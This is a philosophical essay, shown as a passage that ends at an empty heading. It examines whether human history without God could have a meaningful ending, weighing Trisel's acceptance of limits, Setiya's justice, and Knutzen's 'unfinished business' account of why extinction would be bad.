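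Mulgan's cosmic purpose gives human beings no role, so it neither demeans them nor gives their lives meaning. If the universe exists to produce something on the far side of the galaxy, that fact does not make a teacher's life in Leeds meaningful. She would have to find meaning in the good she does for her pupils, as an atheist would also say.

### Works that have served their purpose

Trisel argues that it would not matter if everything people had made disappeared along with them, because most people work to improve their own lives or other people's. An astronomer, for instance, wants to add to human understanding of the universe. Once humans are gone, nobody needs astronomy, and the work has served its purpose.

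In one passage, Seachris measures a good life by its impact and writes that, on this measure, futility looms in a godless universe, since even finding a cure for cancer ends up not mattering. Trisel replies by asking readers to suppose that humanity will exist for another 100,000 years and that a scientist finds a cure within the next year. If she immediately loses her research and nobody else ever finds a cure, people will suffer from cancer throughout that time. If the cure would have saved five million people a year, 500 billion people will die because it was lost. If her research instead survives until humanity dies out, nobody will die because of its loss.

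This is a convincing reply to the claim that the cure never mattered, but it does not show that extinction is harmless. A hospital has no further use for its medicines once all its patients have died, yet nobody would call that a success. The cure would have served its purpose in the sense that nobody was left to need it, and whether that is good depends on why nobody is left.

The argument also doesn't cover everything people make. Trisel notes that some people work for the benefit of other animals, and a wetland that someone restored for wading birds would still be useful to the birds after the last human died. Someone might also think that a great symphony is good in itself, apart from its benefit to listeners, so it would be better if it existed for longer. Trisel answers by citing the philosopher James Lenman, who grants that the existence of great works may be good in itself but sees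 no obvious reason why they would contribute more value by lasting longer. This seems right about a score in a vault that nobody will ever open again. A symphony that people play for three hundred years does more good than one they play for a week, but the number of people who hear it easily explains the difference.

### Can an ending be good if nobody is left to judge it?

If God exists, someone will be there to judge human history after the last human dies. If not, there may be no one left to feel the sense of finality that Carroll describes. Trisel says that people can imagine being at the end of the story and judge it from there. People can do this now, and the last generation could too. That leaves open what would make it true, after they die, that the ending was good.

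Value non-naturalists, who hold that goodness is a further fact beyond the natural ones, have the simplest answer. Suppose the last people on earth share what they have and look after one another until they die. A non-naturalist can say that this was good, whether or not anyone remembers it. Craig asks who, in a world without God, is to judge that Hitler's values were worse than a saint's. A non-naturalist will reply that facts about value, like facts about arithmetic, don't need a judge. She must still explain what these facts are and how anyone comes to know them, which is a serious difficulty. But the difficulty applies to all value, so it is no harder to explain how the last day of history could be good than how today could be.

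Naturalists about value think that the goodness of the ending consists in natural facts, such as that the last people suffered little and kept their promises. Such facts remain true without witnesses. The last woolly mammoth died in a particular place, even if nobody saw it and no trace remains. Some naturalists define the good as what people would approve of if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. They can still call the ending good after everyone has died, because their definition does not require anyone to be alive to approve.

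Subjectivists, who think that value depends on people's actual attitudes, have more difficulty explaining how an ending could be good without God or a cosmic purpose. The absence of attitudes after extinction doesn't rule it out, because people care about what happens after they die, which is why they make wills. Someone alive today can hope that the last generation dies peacefully, and by her standards a peaceful end would be a good one. The last generation could also judge its own ending as it approached.

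Subjectivism runs into trouble when these judgements conflict. The last generation might, for example, cause its own extinction through carelessness, then take a drug that makes everyone feel proud of how history turned out. People alive today would probably call this a terrible ending, while the last generation would call it a triumph. A subjectivist can say that the ending is terrible by one set of attitudes and splendid by the other, but not that the last generation is mistaken. Trisel, whose account relies on objective values, adds that subjectivism would make it hard to compare populations, since some people set themselves lofty goals and others easy ones. A subjectivist could try to settle the conflict by counting only the attitudes people would have if they were undrugged and knew the facts. She could then say that the last generation was wrong, but she would have to give up the claim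 that value depends on people's actual attitudes.

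## What could a good ending be without God?

Feeling proud of an ending doesn't make it good, since the right drug could make the last generation proud of a terrible one. Trisel describes an ending he thinks would deserve pride. Humanity lasts for a long time and makes great discoveries, including how life began and a "Theory of Everything". It then dies out through no fault of its own. People know that everything they have made will be lost, but they don't mind, because it has served its purpose. After struggling with death and their other limits from the beginning, they eventually reason their way to accepting and appreciating them. Trisel allows that other endings might be just as good.

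Trisel offers this in reply to Seachris, who compares human history to a courtship that is going to end badly. Trisel agrees that a couple would enjoy their courtship less if they knew this. But he says people know only that humanity will end, not that it will end badly.

### Why acceptance might give closure

Trisel thinks a godless history can reach closure only if people resolve the conflict Seachris describes between what they want most and what the universe can give them. For example, they want to live forever and they want their works to last. People could resolve the conflict by getting what they want or by no longer wanting it, but Trisel thinks only the second is possible. In his view, people can give up these desires because nobody is born with them or forced to keep them. He notes that Buddhists recommend something similar as a way to end suffering.

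Trisel finds no culminating achievement in Russell's picture of a universe in ruins. Discovering how life began would be one, but people would still reach the end with their oldest conflict unresolved. Trisel thinks accepting this conflict might itself count as the culminating achievement, because acceptance would be extremely hard for any species whose deepest desires the world could not satisfy.

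Seachris doubts that many people could give up these desires, because how stories end matters so much to them. Trisel replies that forgiving someone is difficult too, yet many people manage it once they see that it relieves their anger and anguish. This is a fair answer to the charge that acceptance is too hard. But a woman who forgives a friend for lying gives up her resentment and still believes that he should have told the truth. If accepting death is like forgiving, people could stop being anguished about it and still think that it would be better to live longer. That is easier to imagine than a species that no longer minds dying, and it may be all that a good ending needs. People still wouldn't get what they want, though, so Trisel would have to say that closure comes from ending the anguish and not the desire.

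The fact that people acquire these desires after birth gives Trisel's view little support, because acquired traits can be hard to lose. Few adults can lose their accents, for example. Better evidence for his view is that some people, such as Hauskeller, report that they don't have these desires.

Trisel also wants people to appreciate their limits, not just put up with them. He thinks ideals often look worse on inspection, and he quotes two writers on heaven, Colleen McDannell and Bernhard Lang, who say that modern scepticism has left only "minimalist, meager, and dry" teachings about it. He mainly argues that without limits, people would have nothing to overcome. The moon landing was a great achievement largely because it was difficult. If people were born able to jump to the moon, walking on it would add no meaning to anyone's life. If they were born knowing everything, Einstein would have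 had nothing to discover.

This shows that people need some limits, but not that they need the ones they have. Smallpox gave Jenner and his successors something to overcome, but nobody should be glad that it existed. Death also differs from the distance to the moon, because nobody overcomes it. The moon landing is a reason to appreciate limits that people can overcome, whereas Trisel's ending requires them to accept limits they can't. And if Einstein needed something left to discover, so will physicists born after the Theory of Everything is complete, which is a reason not to complete it long before humanity ends.

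### Resolving a conflict or dropping it

If a novel ended with its detective giving up a case because he no longer cared who committed the murder, the case would be unsolved and the novel would have no closure in Carroll's sense. But some novels do end with a character giving up a desire. Suppose a man spends thirty years trying to win his father's approval and finally realises that he doesn't need it. The reader wanted to know what would become of him, and his change of heart is an answer. He wanted the approval for himself, so he could stop wanting it without wronging anyone. The detective can't settle the case by losing interest, because the victim's family have a claim to the truth whatever he feels.

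Wanting to live for ever is like wanting the father's approval, in that a woman can stop wanting either without giving anyone else grounds for complaint. Her reason for stopping still matters. If she thinks carefully about what an endless life would be like and decides that she doesn't need one, she isn't fooling herself like the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes are sour because he can't reach them. Trisel says that people will reach acceptance by using their reason, which rules out both the fox's self-deception and the drug.

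However, Trisel also lists suffering and injustice among the things that trouble people about a godless universe, and acceptance is the wrong response to those. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, says in Maden's interview *Life is Hard* (2022) that accepting something can be a failure to acknowledge how bad it is, and that people should protest even against evils they cannot change. Epictetus, a Stoic who had been a slave, taught people to reconcile themselves to what they could not control. The novelist Henry James, reviewing a translation of Epictetus in the 1860s, imagined a black person in the American South repeating that advice. Trisel's acceptance might therefore settle people's worries about their own deaths and their own work, but it would not resolve the worst conflicts in human history.

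### Does everyone have to accept death?

It is too late for everyone to accept death, since billions of people have already died without doing so. If only the last generation has to accept it, humanity could have a good ending even though nearly everyone who ever lived was afraid to die. The last generation's calm would not help a medieval peasant who died terrified. It could count as the end of his struggle only if humanity were a single character who was afraid in one century and at peace in another. Trisel rejects holism, the view that would allow him to treat humanity this way.

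Trisel may mean that acceptance will spread gradually until most people share it. In that case, acceptance need not come at the end, because individual meanings add up to the same total whichever generation contributes them.

A late acceptance could still add to the sum by completing what earlier people began. Epicurus taught more than two thousand years ago that death is nothing to fear. If the last generation accepts death partly because of what he and others taught, those teachers' work will have succeeded more fully and their lives may be more meaningful, as Susan B. Anthony's was when women won the vote. But the addition would be small, because only a small minority of people have ever worked toward such acceptance.

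Trisel claims only weak closure, so a small addition may be enough for him. He cites Carroll's observation that soap operas and histories of nations have long middles and no closure. People still follow soap operas for decades, and a human history without closure could also be worth having.

### Setiya on justice

In the chapter on absurdity in *Life Is Hard* (2022), Setiya argues that human history could reach a good resolution through justice. When people ask about the meaning of life, he says, they are asking for something like the meaning of a work of art. Someone who understands what a painting means knows what attitude to take towards it. Similarly, the meaning of human life would lie in "truths that will tell us how to feel" about human life as a whole (quoted in Gallers, *The meaning of life and other absurd and hopeful things*, 2024). Religions offer such truths by assuring people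 that some larger story reconciles them to life's suffering.

An atheist needs a true story that does this. Setiya explains in Nautilus' *Life Is Hard. And That's Good* (2022) that the story has to cover the future, because human life as a whole includes whatever people do next. Nobody yet knows what shape history will have, and he expects it to depend on the next hundreds and thousands of years. He agreed with his interviewer that it was too early to tell what the meaning of life is.

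Setiya thinks human history is hard to affirm because it contains so much suffering and injustice. In his view, people could affirm it if they slowly achieved a reasonably just society. The Los Angeles Review of Books quotes his hope that humanity will "limp slowly, painfully, contingently" towards a justice that repairs the atrocities of the past as far as it can. He therefore claims only that human life could have a meaning, depending on how history goes, and that this is partly up to us. The New Humanist notes that he acknowledges a resemblance to Hegel and Marx but, unlike them, does not think any outcome is inevitable.

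Setiya's argument does not require the just society to be perfect or to last forever, so extinction does not by itself defeat his hope. But his definition of meaning also allows for bad endings. If history ended with a few rulers enslaving everyone else, human life would have a meaning by his definition, though a dreadful one, because that truth would give people reason to feel horrified. Setiya wants a history that people can affirm, and he still has to show that justice would make it one.

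### One story for humanity but not for a person

Setiya advises individuals not to think of their lives as a single story. In his summary of *Life Is Hard*, he says that people who narrate their lives tend to describe a quest, and that those who define their lives by one quest let its outcome define them. If it fails, they think of themselves as failures, when they have only failed at something. He adds in MIT News' *Facing reality, however painful it may be* that they also lose touch with the rest of their lives, such as their attachments to other people and the small things they do.

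Setiya also complains that the satisfaction of a project always lies in the future or the past, and that completing one removes something meaningful from a person's life. He calls projects telic because they aim at a final state, as walking home does. An activity without such an aim, like going for a walk, is atelic. Setiya doesn't want anyone to give up projects, but he thinks people should also value the process. He told Nautilus that it matters whether a doctor saves her patient, but that trying to save lives is worthwhile even when a patient dies.

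Yet he wants people to think of human history as one grand narrative, which surprises Helena de Bres, the philosopher who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books. Part of the explanation is that he is answering two different questions. A person can live well without any view of her life as a whole, but someone who asks about the meaning of human life wants to know how to feel about all of it, and that depends on how all of it goes. People are also less free to abandon justice than a personal ambition, such as becoming a concert pianist, which they can give up without wronging anybody. A government that gives up trying to compensate the people whose land it took wrongs them.

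Setiya's advice to individuals still counts against his view of history. If a person who defines her life by one quest risks failing completely, so does a species that defines its history by one. A single tyranny in humanity's last century could make all of earlier history a failure, even though that history contains far more than any one life. Setiya could avoid this by treating justice as he treats medicine. People who treat each other fairly are doing something worthwhile now, whether or not their descendants follow them. But then we can already say that human history has some of the meaning he hopes for.

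### Is justice the only good that would do?

In the Los Angeles Review of Books, de Bres supports pursuing justice but sees no argument for treating it as the only good that could make humanity's existence meaningful. She prefers the advice in the rest of Setiya's book, which is to appreciate many small goods. She thinks artists, teachers, scientists, athletes and parents can lead meaningful lives, as campaigners for justice can. On her reading, Setiya would have to say that such lives are valuable but ultimately meaningless if humanity never achieves justice.

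Setiya can deny this, because he too separates meaning in life from the meaning of human history. A teacher's life could be meaningful even if history ended badly. But de Bres can ask why knowledge, art or love could not give meaning to history as a whole. Even if the struggle for justice failed in the end, people would still have worked out the age of the universe and written *Middlemarch*.

A defender of Setiya could answer that only justice addresses what makes history so hard to affirm. No scientific discovery reconciles anyone to the slave trade, because it has nothing to do with what was wrong with it, whereas abolition and compensation do. This is a good reason to think that history can't end well without a great deal of justice, but it doesn't show that justice is enough. De Bres understands the justice in question as a fair distribution of the goods of life. If the last people on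 earth divided their food fairly but had no music, friendship or curiosity, there would be little in their society to affirm.

Setiya seems to agree. He told Nautilus that when Simone Weil met Simone de Beauvoir, Beauvoir said that the meaning of life mattered as well as justice for the poor. Weil retorted that Beauvoir had clearly never gone hungry. Setiya thinks Beauvoir had a point. People fight injustice so that everyone can have a life worth living, and he says such lives need art, philosophy and science. If those goods are part of what makes history worth affirming, de Bres can reply that a history rich in them is worth affirming to some extent even if it is not fully just. More plausibly, meaning comes in degrees, and people add to it both by righting wrongs and by making good things.

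Some philosophers would doubt that even perfect justice could stop life from being absurd. Cullity's (2023) review of Setiya's book, *Kieran Setiya, Life is Hard*, cites Nagel's essay *The Absurd*, which explains absurdity differently. Nagel thinks life seems absurd because people take it seriously and yet can always step back and doubt whether the things they take seriously matter. They can doubt any larger cause in the same way, including the progress of history, so the citizens of a just society could still wonder what the point of it was. Nagel recommends living with this doubt ironically. Setiya can reply that he is dealing with a different worry, because someone who is appalled by the history of slavery already thinks that some things matter.

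### Can later justice do anything for the dead?

Setiya told Maden that a just society would not make up for the terrible injustices of the past, but that he could accept a history that led to one. The victims of those injustices might not agree, and we can no longer ask them. In 1937, the German thinkers Walter Benjamin and Max Horkheimer disagreed about whether anyone could still do something for such victims.

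Benjamin had claimed in an essay on the collector Eduard Fuchs that the past is not finished. Horkheimer, who directed the Institute for Social Research, the home of the Frankfurt School, objected in a letter that past injustice is over and the people who were killed really are dead. He wrote that anyone who seriously thinks the past is still open has to believe in the Last Judgment. He added that good and bad might differ here, since nobody can repair past suffering, while past happiness largely vanishes with time.

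Benjamin copied part of the letter into the notes for his *Arcades Project*, an unfinished study of nineteenth-century Paris, and replied to it there. He wrote that history is a form of remembrance as well as a science, and that remembrance can alter what science has established. It can complete incomplete happiness and reopen suffering that seemed to be over. Benjamin admitted that this was theology. He thought the experience of remembering makes it impossible to understand history without any theology, though historians should not write in directly theological terms. In *On the Concept of History* (1940), he warned that even the dead would not be safe if the enemy won.

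Horkheimer is right about pain and death. A later event can make a new description of a killing true, as Danto showed, but it can't change what the victim went through. But some of what matters to a victim can still happen after he dies. In 1950, the British authorities hanged Timothy Evans for murdering his baby daughter, though he had accused his neighbour, John Christie. Three years later the police found several bodies at Christie's home, and in 1966 the Queen granted Evans a posthumous pardon. Evans had wanted people to know that he was innocent, and after his death they came to know it. If Anthony's life could go better because women won the vote after she died, Evans's could go slightly better because of the pardon. This requires no Last Judgment or other theology, only that what people want for themselves can include things that happen after they die.

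Justice may therefore help more of the dead than prosperity can. The slaves who dug canals had no stake in the water, but many of them must have wanted their children to be free, and abolition gave some of their descendants that freedom. But justice cannot help everyone. Most victims of injustice are unknown, so nobody can clear their names. A child who starved in 1315 because heavy rain had ruined the harvest may have been unlucky rather than wronged, which would leave no injustice to repair. Setiya asks only for as much repair as is possible, and little is usually possible for the dead.

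Much of what people call repairing the past is done for the living. *Speaking Truth to Reconciliation*, an article about political transitions, discusses Mrs Kondile, a South African woman who lost both her son and the sense that anyone would protect her from harm or help her if it came. The article describes justice as redressing the past for the sake of a future that past harms do not fully determine. That purpose would matter less if little future were left. An abstract for the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2024) raises the question of what would happen to the need to rectify historical injustice if we knew that humanity would die out in two hundred years. Rebuilding trust between two communities would then benefit fewer generations. But clearing an innocent man's name would be as worthwhile as ever, because it is done for him, and more urgent, because soon nobody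 could do it. Someone can accept this and still agree with Knutzen, who denies that justice gives people a reason to continue the species.

### Which endings would fail?

Trisel and Setiya would disagree about several ways in which humanity could end.

| How humanity ends | By Trisel's standard | By Setiya's standard |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone next year | Fails, because most people have not accepted their limits | Fails, because people have not achieved justice |
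| A just society dies out still longing for immortality | Lacks closure | Succeeds |
| The last generation accepts death but keeps slaves | Has closure | Fails |
| A just society that accepts death destroys itself through carelessness | Differs from his good ending, because people are at fault | Unclear |
| A just society lasts a thousand years, then a tyranny takes over for the last fifty | Depends on whether the last people accept their limits | Probably fails |

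The slave-keeping society is the hardest case for Trisel. He could reply that slavery prevents people from leading meaningful lives, so humanity's total would be lower. But the ending would still have closure in his sense if both slaves and owners had come to terms with their limits. Most people would think this ending worse than that of the just society whose members longed to live for ever. The just society's ending is sad, but its members wronged nobody by wanting more life.

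The tyranny is a harder case for Setiya. It lasts fifty years, after a thousand years of justice, and can't undo what people gained from living in the just society. If it nevertheless deprives human history of its meaning, his view comes close to strong closure, which implausibly makes the meaning of Rosalind Franklin's life depend on how it ended. He could instead say that the tyranny makes history less worth affirming, but that the thousand years of justice still count for a great deal.

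## Would extinction be bad because humanity's work is unfinished?

If an asteroid killed everyone next year, Trisel and Setiya would both say that history had ended badly, because people would have left something important undone. Most philosophers who write about extinction explain why it would be bad without mentioning endings. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out a puzzle for them. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference is that other people will outlive them, and it is not obvious why that matters so much.

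### The people who would never live

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the English philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best of these and the death of everyone the worst. Parfit thought the bigger difference lay between the two wars, because survivors of the first could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time. He expected most people to think it lay between peace and the first war. In a world of 8 billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill only 80 million more.

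Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, calls this kind of explanation the opportunity cost view. On this view, extinction is bad because it prevents the well-being of everyone who would otherwise have lived. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who want people to give much more weight to the distant future, defend versions of it. Extinction could prevent at least 10^16 future lives, more than a million for each person alive today, according to an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019).

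The opportunity cost view depends on the claim that adding a happy person to the world makes it better. Many people doubt this. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, it seems odd to say that they have made the world worse, since nobody has missed out. Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality.

The intuition of neutrality also has problems. Suppose a couple could have a daughter whose well-being would be 5 if they stayed where they are and 8 if they moved. If adding her at either level leaves the world exactly as good as it was without her, the two outcomes are equally good, even though she would be better off if they moved. Defenders of neutrality can reply that the world with her is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without her, but they then have to explain what other relation holds between the two.

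Owen Clifton raises a different objection in an abstract on Queen's University's website. He notes that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. A hundred billion people who each have a well-being of 1 have twice the total of one billion people at 50. Yet losing the utopia seems far worse.

### Explanations that leave possible people out

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) describes two philosophers, Johann Frick and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who deny that anyone has an interest in being brought into existence. Both still think causing human extinction would be wrong, but for different reasons.

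Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a culture might be, and that the right response to such value is to try to sustain it. Bare survival is not enough for him. He imagines a world where each generation vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species would survive, but without history, traditions or any ties between parents and children, it would have lost much of what makes humanity valuable. Finneron-Burns remarks in *‘Humanity’* that people who talk about humanity this way seem to treat it almost as a corporate entity, independent of its members. Trisel has the same worry about holism.

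Finneron-Burns is a contractualist, so she judges an act by whether any individual could reasonably object to a principle that allowed it. People who never exist cannot object. In her view, causing extinction is wrong when it would kill or traumatise existing people or make them suffer. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody minded, these reasons would not apply. But her account is about what makes extinction *wrong*, so someone could accept it and still think a gentle, voluntary extinction would be a great loss.

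Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong earlier people who made sacrifices for posterity. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift, and Kaczmarek and Beard think that people who ended humanity would wrong the dead in a similar way.

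Finneron-Burns criticises this argument in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She thinks that betraying someone's trust requires a prior agreement, and that nobody has one with the dead. If a man gives his neighbours a million dollars hoping they will start a college fund, and they spend it on their kitchen, she does not think they have betrayed him. Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours have betrayed him, though perhaps with adequate justification. They add that a sacrifice becomes more worthwhile the more good comes of it, however worthwhile it already is.

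This makes the obligation to the dead very hard to fulfil. A soldier who died to free France in 1944 achieved his aim when France was free. If every further century of happy life makes his death more worthwhile, people will always have another reason to keep humanity going for his sake. Kaczmarek and Beard limit what the living owe by how much they would have to sacrifice, but it seems more natural to say that the soldier has already got what he died for.

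### What Bennett thought was unfinished

In *On maximizing happiness*, Bennett (1978) held that only the welfare of actual people counts, whether they live now or later. On this view, creating someone who will be miserable is wrong, because an actual person will then suffer, but declining to create someone who would have been happy deprives no actual person of happiness.

Bennett nevertheless wanted humanity to continue. He thought "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it had been an exciting story and some of its long-term endeavours were not yet complete. He treated this as a personal preference and did not claim that anyone else had to share it. Knutzen asks whether it also points to a reason that others should accept. He does not need the opportunity cost view to be false. He suspects that it is partly true, and offers Bennett's idea as a further explanation of why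 extinction would be bad. (Kaczmarek and Beard also use the phrase "unfinished business" for their own view, but they are concerned with past sacrifices, whereas Knutzen is concerned with projects that people have yet to complete.)

Knutzen starts from how recently most cultural change began. Human beings have existed for roughly 300,000 years but have farmed for only the last 12,000, or 4 per cent of that time. The theories of relativity and quantum mechanics are about a century old. Unlike chimpanzees, people build on what earlier generations learned, and they do not seem close to running out of things to learn. Extinction would end this development, which is partly why Knutzen thinks it would be bad. Unlike many older theories, his account does not assume that progress is inevitable or that Europe leads it.

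### Making progress and keeping going

Knutzen distinguishes two ways a cultural activity could give people a reason to continue. An activity has *perpetuation-value* if keeping it going is good, whether or not it makes progress. It has *progress-value* if it aims at a worthwhile goal, so that reaching the goal or getting closer to it is good.

Knutzen's main example of progress-value is science. Its goal is to understand nature systematically, and people understand much more of it now than in 1600. He assumes that art has no such goal. When Picasso visited the prehistoric paintings in the Lascaux cave, he reportedly said that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It would be good if people went on painting, but it makes no sense to ask how close they are to finishing. Knutzen allows that art might help with something that does have a goal, such as understanding human nature.

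Most rival explanations appeal to perpetuation-value. Happiness can go on indefinitely, and so can the traditions that Frick and Samuel Scheffler want to preserve. On these views, people would have as much reason to continue a culture that never changed again as one that was about to discover how life began, if they were equally happy in both and valued what they had.

A project doesn't gain value just because it has an end point. Someone halfway through counting the blades of grass in a park has no reason to count the rest. Knutzen makes the same point about a climber, who has a reason to reach the top only if getting there would be worthwhile.

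He uses a relay race to explain how people can share in a success they do not live to see. When a relay team wins, all its members win, although only one crosses the line. He imagines a race that lasts several lifetimes. The early runners are dead by the time their team wins, but they ran as much of the race as the later ones and are winners too. Someone who spends her life mapping stars could likewise share in a theory that astronomers complete five hundred years later.

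The comparison also helps answer Trisel's doubts about whether humanity can have a meaning of its own. A runner can want her team to win without thinking that the team matters apart from its members. Knutzen's argument therefore requires only that some people carry the work forward, not that humanity is a single agent.

But relay runners all know which race they are in, whereas Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre of the universe, didn't know that his observations would help to overturn his theory. He was still trying to understand the heavens, so he plausibly has a share in what later astronomers discovered. A peasant whose taxes paid for an observatory probably does not, even though the observatory depended on him. If finishing science were valuable only because people earned a share in it, most of humanity would have little stake in it. Knutzen agrees that personal shares can't be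 the main point, because he thinks it would be narcissistic to care about humanity's future discoveries mostly because of one's own small contribution to them.

### Why science and not justice?

Knutzen thinks that only nonmoral goods, such as knowledge, beauty and friendship, can explain why humanity should continue. Moral goods, such as fairness and freedom from exploitation, concern how people should live together if humanity does continue. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but nobody would create more people just to feed them fairly. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, however, might be a reason to keep going.

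This conflicts with Setiya's view that slow progress towards justice could make human history worth affirming. Part of Knutzen's argument is convincing. If all that mattered about justice were that nobody treats anyone unjustly, extinction would achieve it perfectly. For example, an asteroid that killed everyone in 1800 would have ended slavery as completely as abolition did later.

Yet almost everyone thinks that abolition was a far better way for slavery to end. Knutzen could say that it was better only because freed people went on to enjoy knowledge, friendship and the other goods that make life worth living. This is surely most of the reason. But if he counts completing physics as a great collective achievement, it is hard to see why the peaceful abolition of slavery worldwide would not be one too.

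Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, makes this point in reply to Knutzen. He draws on the philosopher Susan Wolf, who thinks people find meaning by actively engaging in worthwhile projects they care about. Her examples of meaningful lives are those of Mother Teresa, Einstein and Cézanne. Masny argues that if a history gets its meaning in the same way as a life, moral and artistic work can give it meaning as well as science.

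He adds that much of this work has no end. Builders will finish the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church begun in the 1880s, but people will not finish making art. They also cannot finish protecting one another from slavery, because someone must always enforce the law against it. So people would have a reason to continue even after science was complete. Knutzen can accept all this by saying that such activities have perpetuation-value, but then he cannot say that only progress towards a goal makes a future meaningful.

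### Meaning without extra welfare

A defender of the opportunity cost view could say that science matters because it benefits people, for example through medicines and the pleasure of understanding things. Knutzen replies that meaning is a separate consideration from welfare. Wolf points out that in a single life, meaning is only one part of what is good for someone. Parents want their daughter's life to be meaningful enough, but few would want it to be as meaningful as possible if she would be lonely and ill throughout.

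To consider history as a whole, Knutzen imagines that cultural progress stops for good a million years from now. People still have friends, contemplate physics and make art, so their individual lives can be full of meaning, but something is missing from their future because nothing new and important will happen in it. He then imagines that people discover a single theory of all the physical forces without being any better off as a result. He thinks the discovery would still be meaningful, and that he can say so without knowing how happy people are.

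He also describes a choice between a longer future in which culture barely develops and a shorter one, with the same average welfare, in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Suppose each generation has 10 billion people with a well-being of 5, and the longer future lasts 2,000 generations and the shorter one 1,000. Total well-being is 100 trillion in the longer future and 50 trillion in the shorter one, so on the opportunity cost view the longer future is twice as good. Knutzen calls the shorter one more meaningful and thinks this is a reason in its favour, though he does not say which future people should choose.

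How strong the example seems depends on one's view of possible people, because the shorter future leaves out 10 trillion happy lives. Someone who accepts the intuition of neutrality doesn't count this as a loss, so she can easily judge the shorter future better. Someone who thinks each of those lives would have made the world better needs a great deal of meaning to outweigh them. She can agree that the shorter future would make the more interesting history book and still deny that it is better. The example contains no argument against her view, although it does show that many people care about something besides total happiness.

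### Does it matter how long the work takes?

Knutzen complains that the opportunity cost view ignores history. On that view, a universe with one enormous generation would be better than one with a trillion generations if it contained more total value. He thinks projects such as science are essentially historical.

Masny imagines that billions of people work together and finish science in fifty years. He compares this with a history in which billions of equally committed people take five thousand years to finish it. The two seem about equally meaningful. In practice, finishing science would take many generations, but so would filling the universe with trillions of happy people. He concludes that Knutzen's view is another kind of opportunity cost view, one that counts lost meaning as well as lost welfare.

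Masny is right that the number of years matters little in itself, but the order of the work still matters. Scientists in the fifty-year history have to discover the atom before they can split it, just as they do in the longer one. People in another history could be just as happy in every decade and work just as hard at physics, but make no lasting progress because they repeatedly lose what they have learned. Progress-value, unlike total welfare, therefore depends on the shape of history, as in the canal example.

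### The chain of lights

Knutzen considers an objection to valuing a pattern across history. Suppose people all over the world held up lights to form a design that would look beautiful from space. If nobody were in space to see it and the people holding the lights got nothing out of it, making the design would be pointless. The long pattern of cultural progress might seem just as pointless if it did not improve anyone's life.

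Knutzen replies that critics who call all progress without welfare pointless are assuming that only welfare matters, which he denies. This is fair, but a critic could equally say that he is assuming the opposite. His second, better reply is that science differs from the lights because people organise it around something worth having, they achieve things together through it, and many of them find meaning in taking part.

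These differences are real, but the value they point to lies in what people do and understand. If machines recorded every fact about nature in a vault and nobody ever read the records, the long effort to understand nature would in one sense be over, but the result would be much like the lights. If a physicist read the records and understood how the universe began, something valuable would have happened, even if she died the next day and was no happier for knowing. So Knutzen can escape the objection as long as he values people's understanding and not the pattern someone would see if they could look at the whole history of discoveries.

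### Does it matter that people have already started?

Knutzen says his view is about important projects that are already "up and running". He accepts that if humanity had never taken on any such project, his view would give no reason to regret its extinction. He admits that this would be implausible if his view were meant to explain fully why extinction would be bad, but he offers it only as part of the explanation.

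Masny thinks he gives up too much. Wolf would say that someone who drifts through life in a haze has a reason to find something worth doing. Likewise, a humanity that had never tried to understand anything or make anything beautiful would have a reason to begin, and extinction would be bad because it would take away the chance.

This seems right, but Knutzen still has to explain what having started adds. He has already said that being halfway up a mountain is no reason to climb the rest. Existing progress makes it easier to finish, which is useful but has nothing to do with stories. Another reason might be that stopping would waste the efforts of the dead, but Knutzen is sceptical of such reasons and sets them aside.

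Given his own example of a relay race, he should probably be less sceptical. If early runners share in a win, they lose something when the later runners drop the baton. Johannes Kepler worked for years to explain how the planets move, and he would have achieved less if everyone had died in 1650 and Newton had never explained why Kepler's laws hold. Kepler need not have sacrificed anything for this to be true, so his case differs from the debt that Kaczmarek and Beard say we owe to people who made sacrifices. What Newton did for Kepler is closer to what later generations did for Susan B. Anthony. An unfinished project gives people a further reason to continue when those who began it wanted it finished.

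Other people's projects also matter because the living care about them. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. An astronomer in the final century might badly want to know whether there is life elsewhere. Her wish gives her a strong reason to prolong the species, but it gives people today a weaker reason than Knutzen wants, because their reason depends on what the last generations happen to care about.

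### Can anyone finish science?

Knutzen allows that nature may not be fully comprehensible, or that human minds may be too limited to comprehend it, but he thinks people can still make progress. The implications of his view for extinction depend on how science would go if humanity survived.

If people finished science in the year 5000, science would no longer give them a reason to continue existing. This is odd, because the goal, as he describes it, is to *possess* systematic comprehension of nature, and people can possess it only while they exist. If comprehension is worth having, it is surely still worth having once it is complete. Science would then have perpetuation-value as well, and extinction in 5001 would be a loss.

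Progress might instead stall permanently before reaching the goal. If extinction came after that, science would be unfinished, but extinction would not be the cause, because people would never have finished it anyway.

Discoveries might also go on forever but become less important. If the next thousand years of science were worth 1/2, the thousand after that 1/4 and so on, the total would get ever closer to 1 without reaching it. This fits Knutzen's claim that progress-value has a limit, unlike total welfare, but not his claim that it implies an end point. People would always have some reason to continue, but after ten thousand years less than a thousandth of the original value would be left to gain, so this reason would be very weak compared with the happiness of the people who could still live.

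### How much does it count for?

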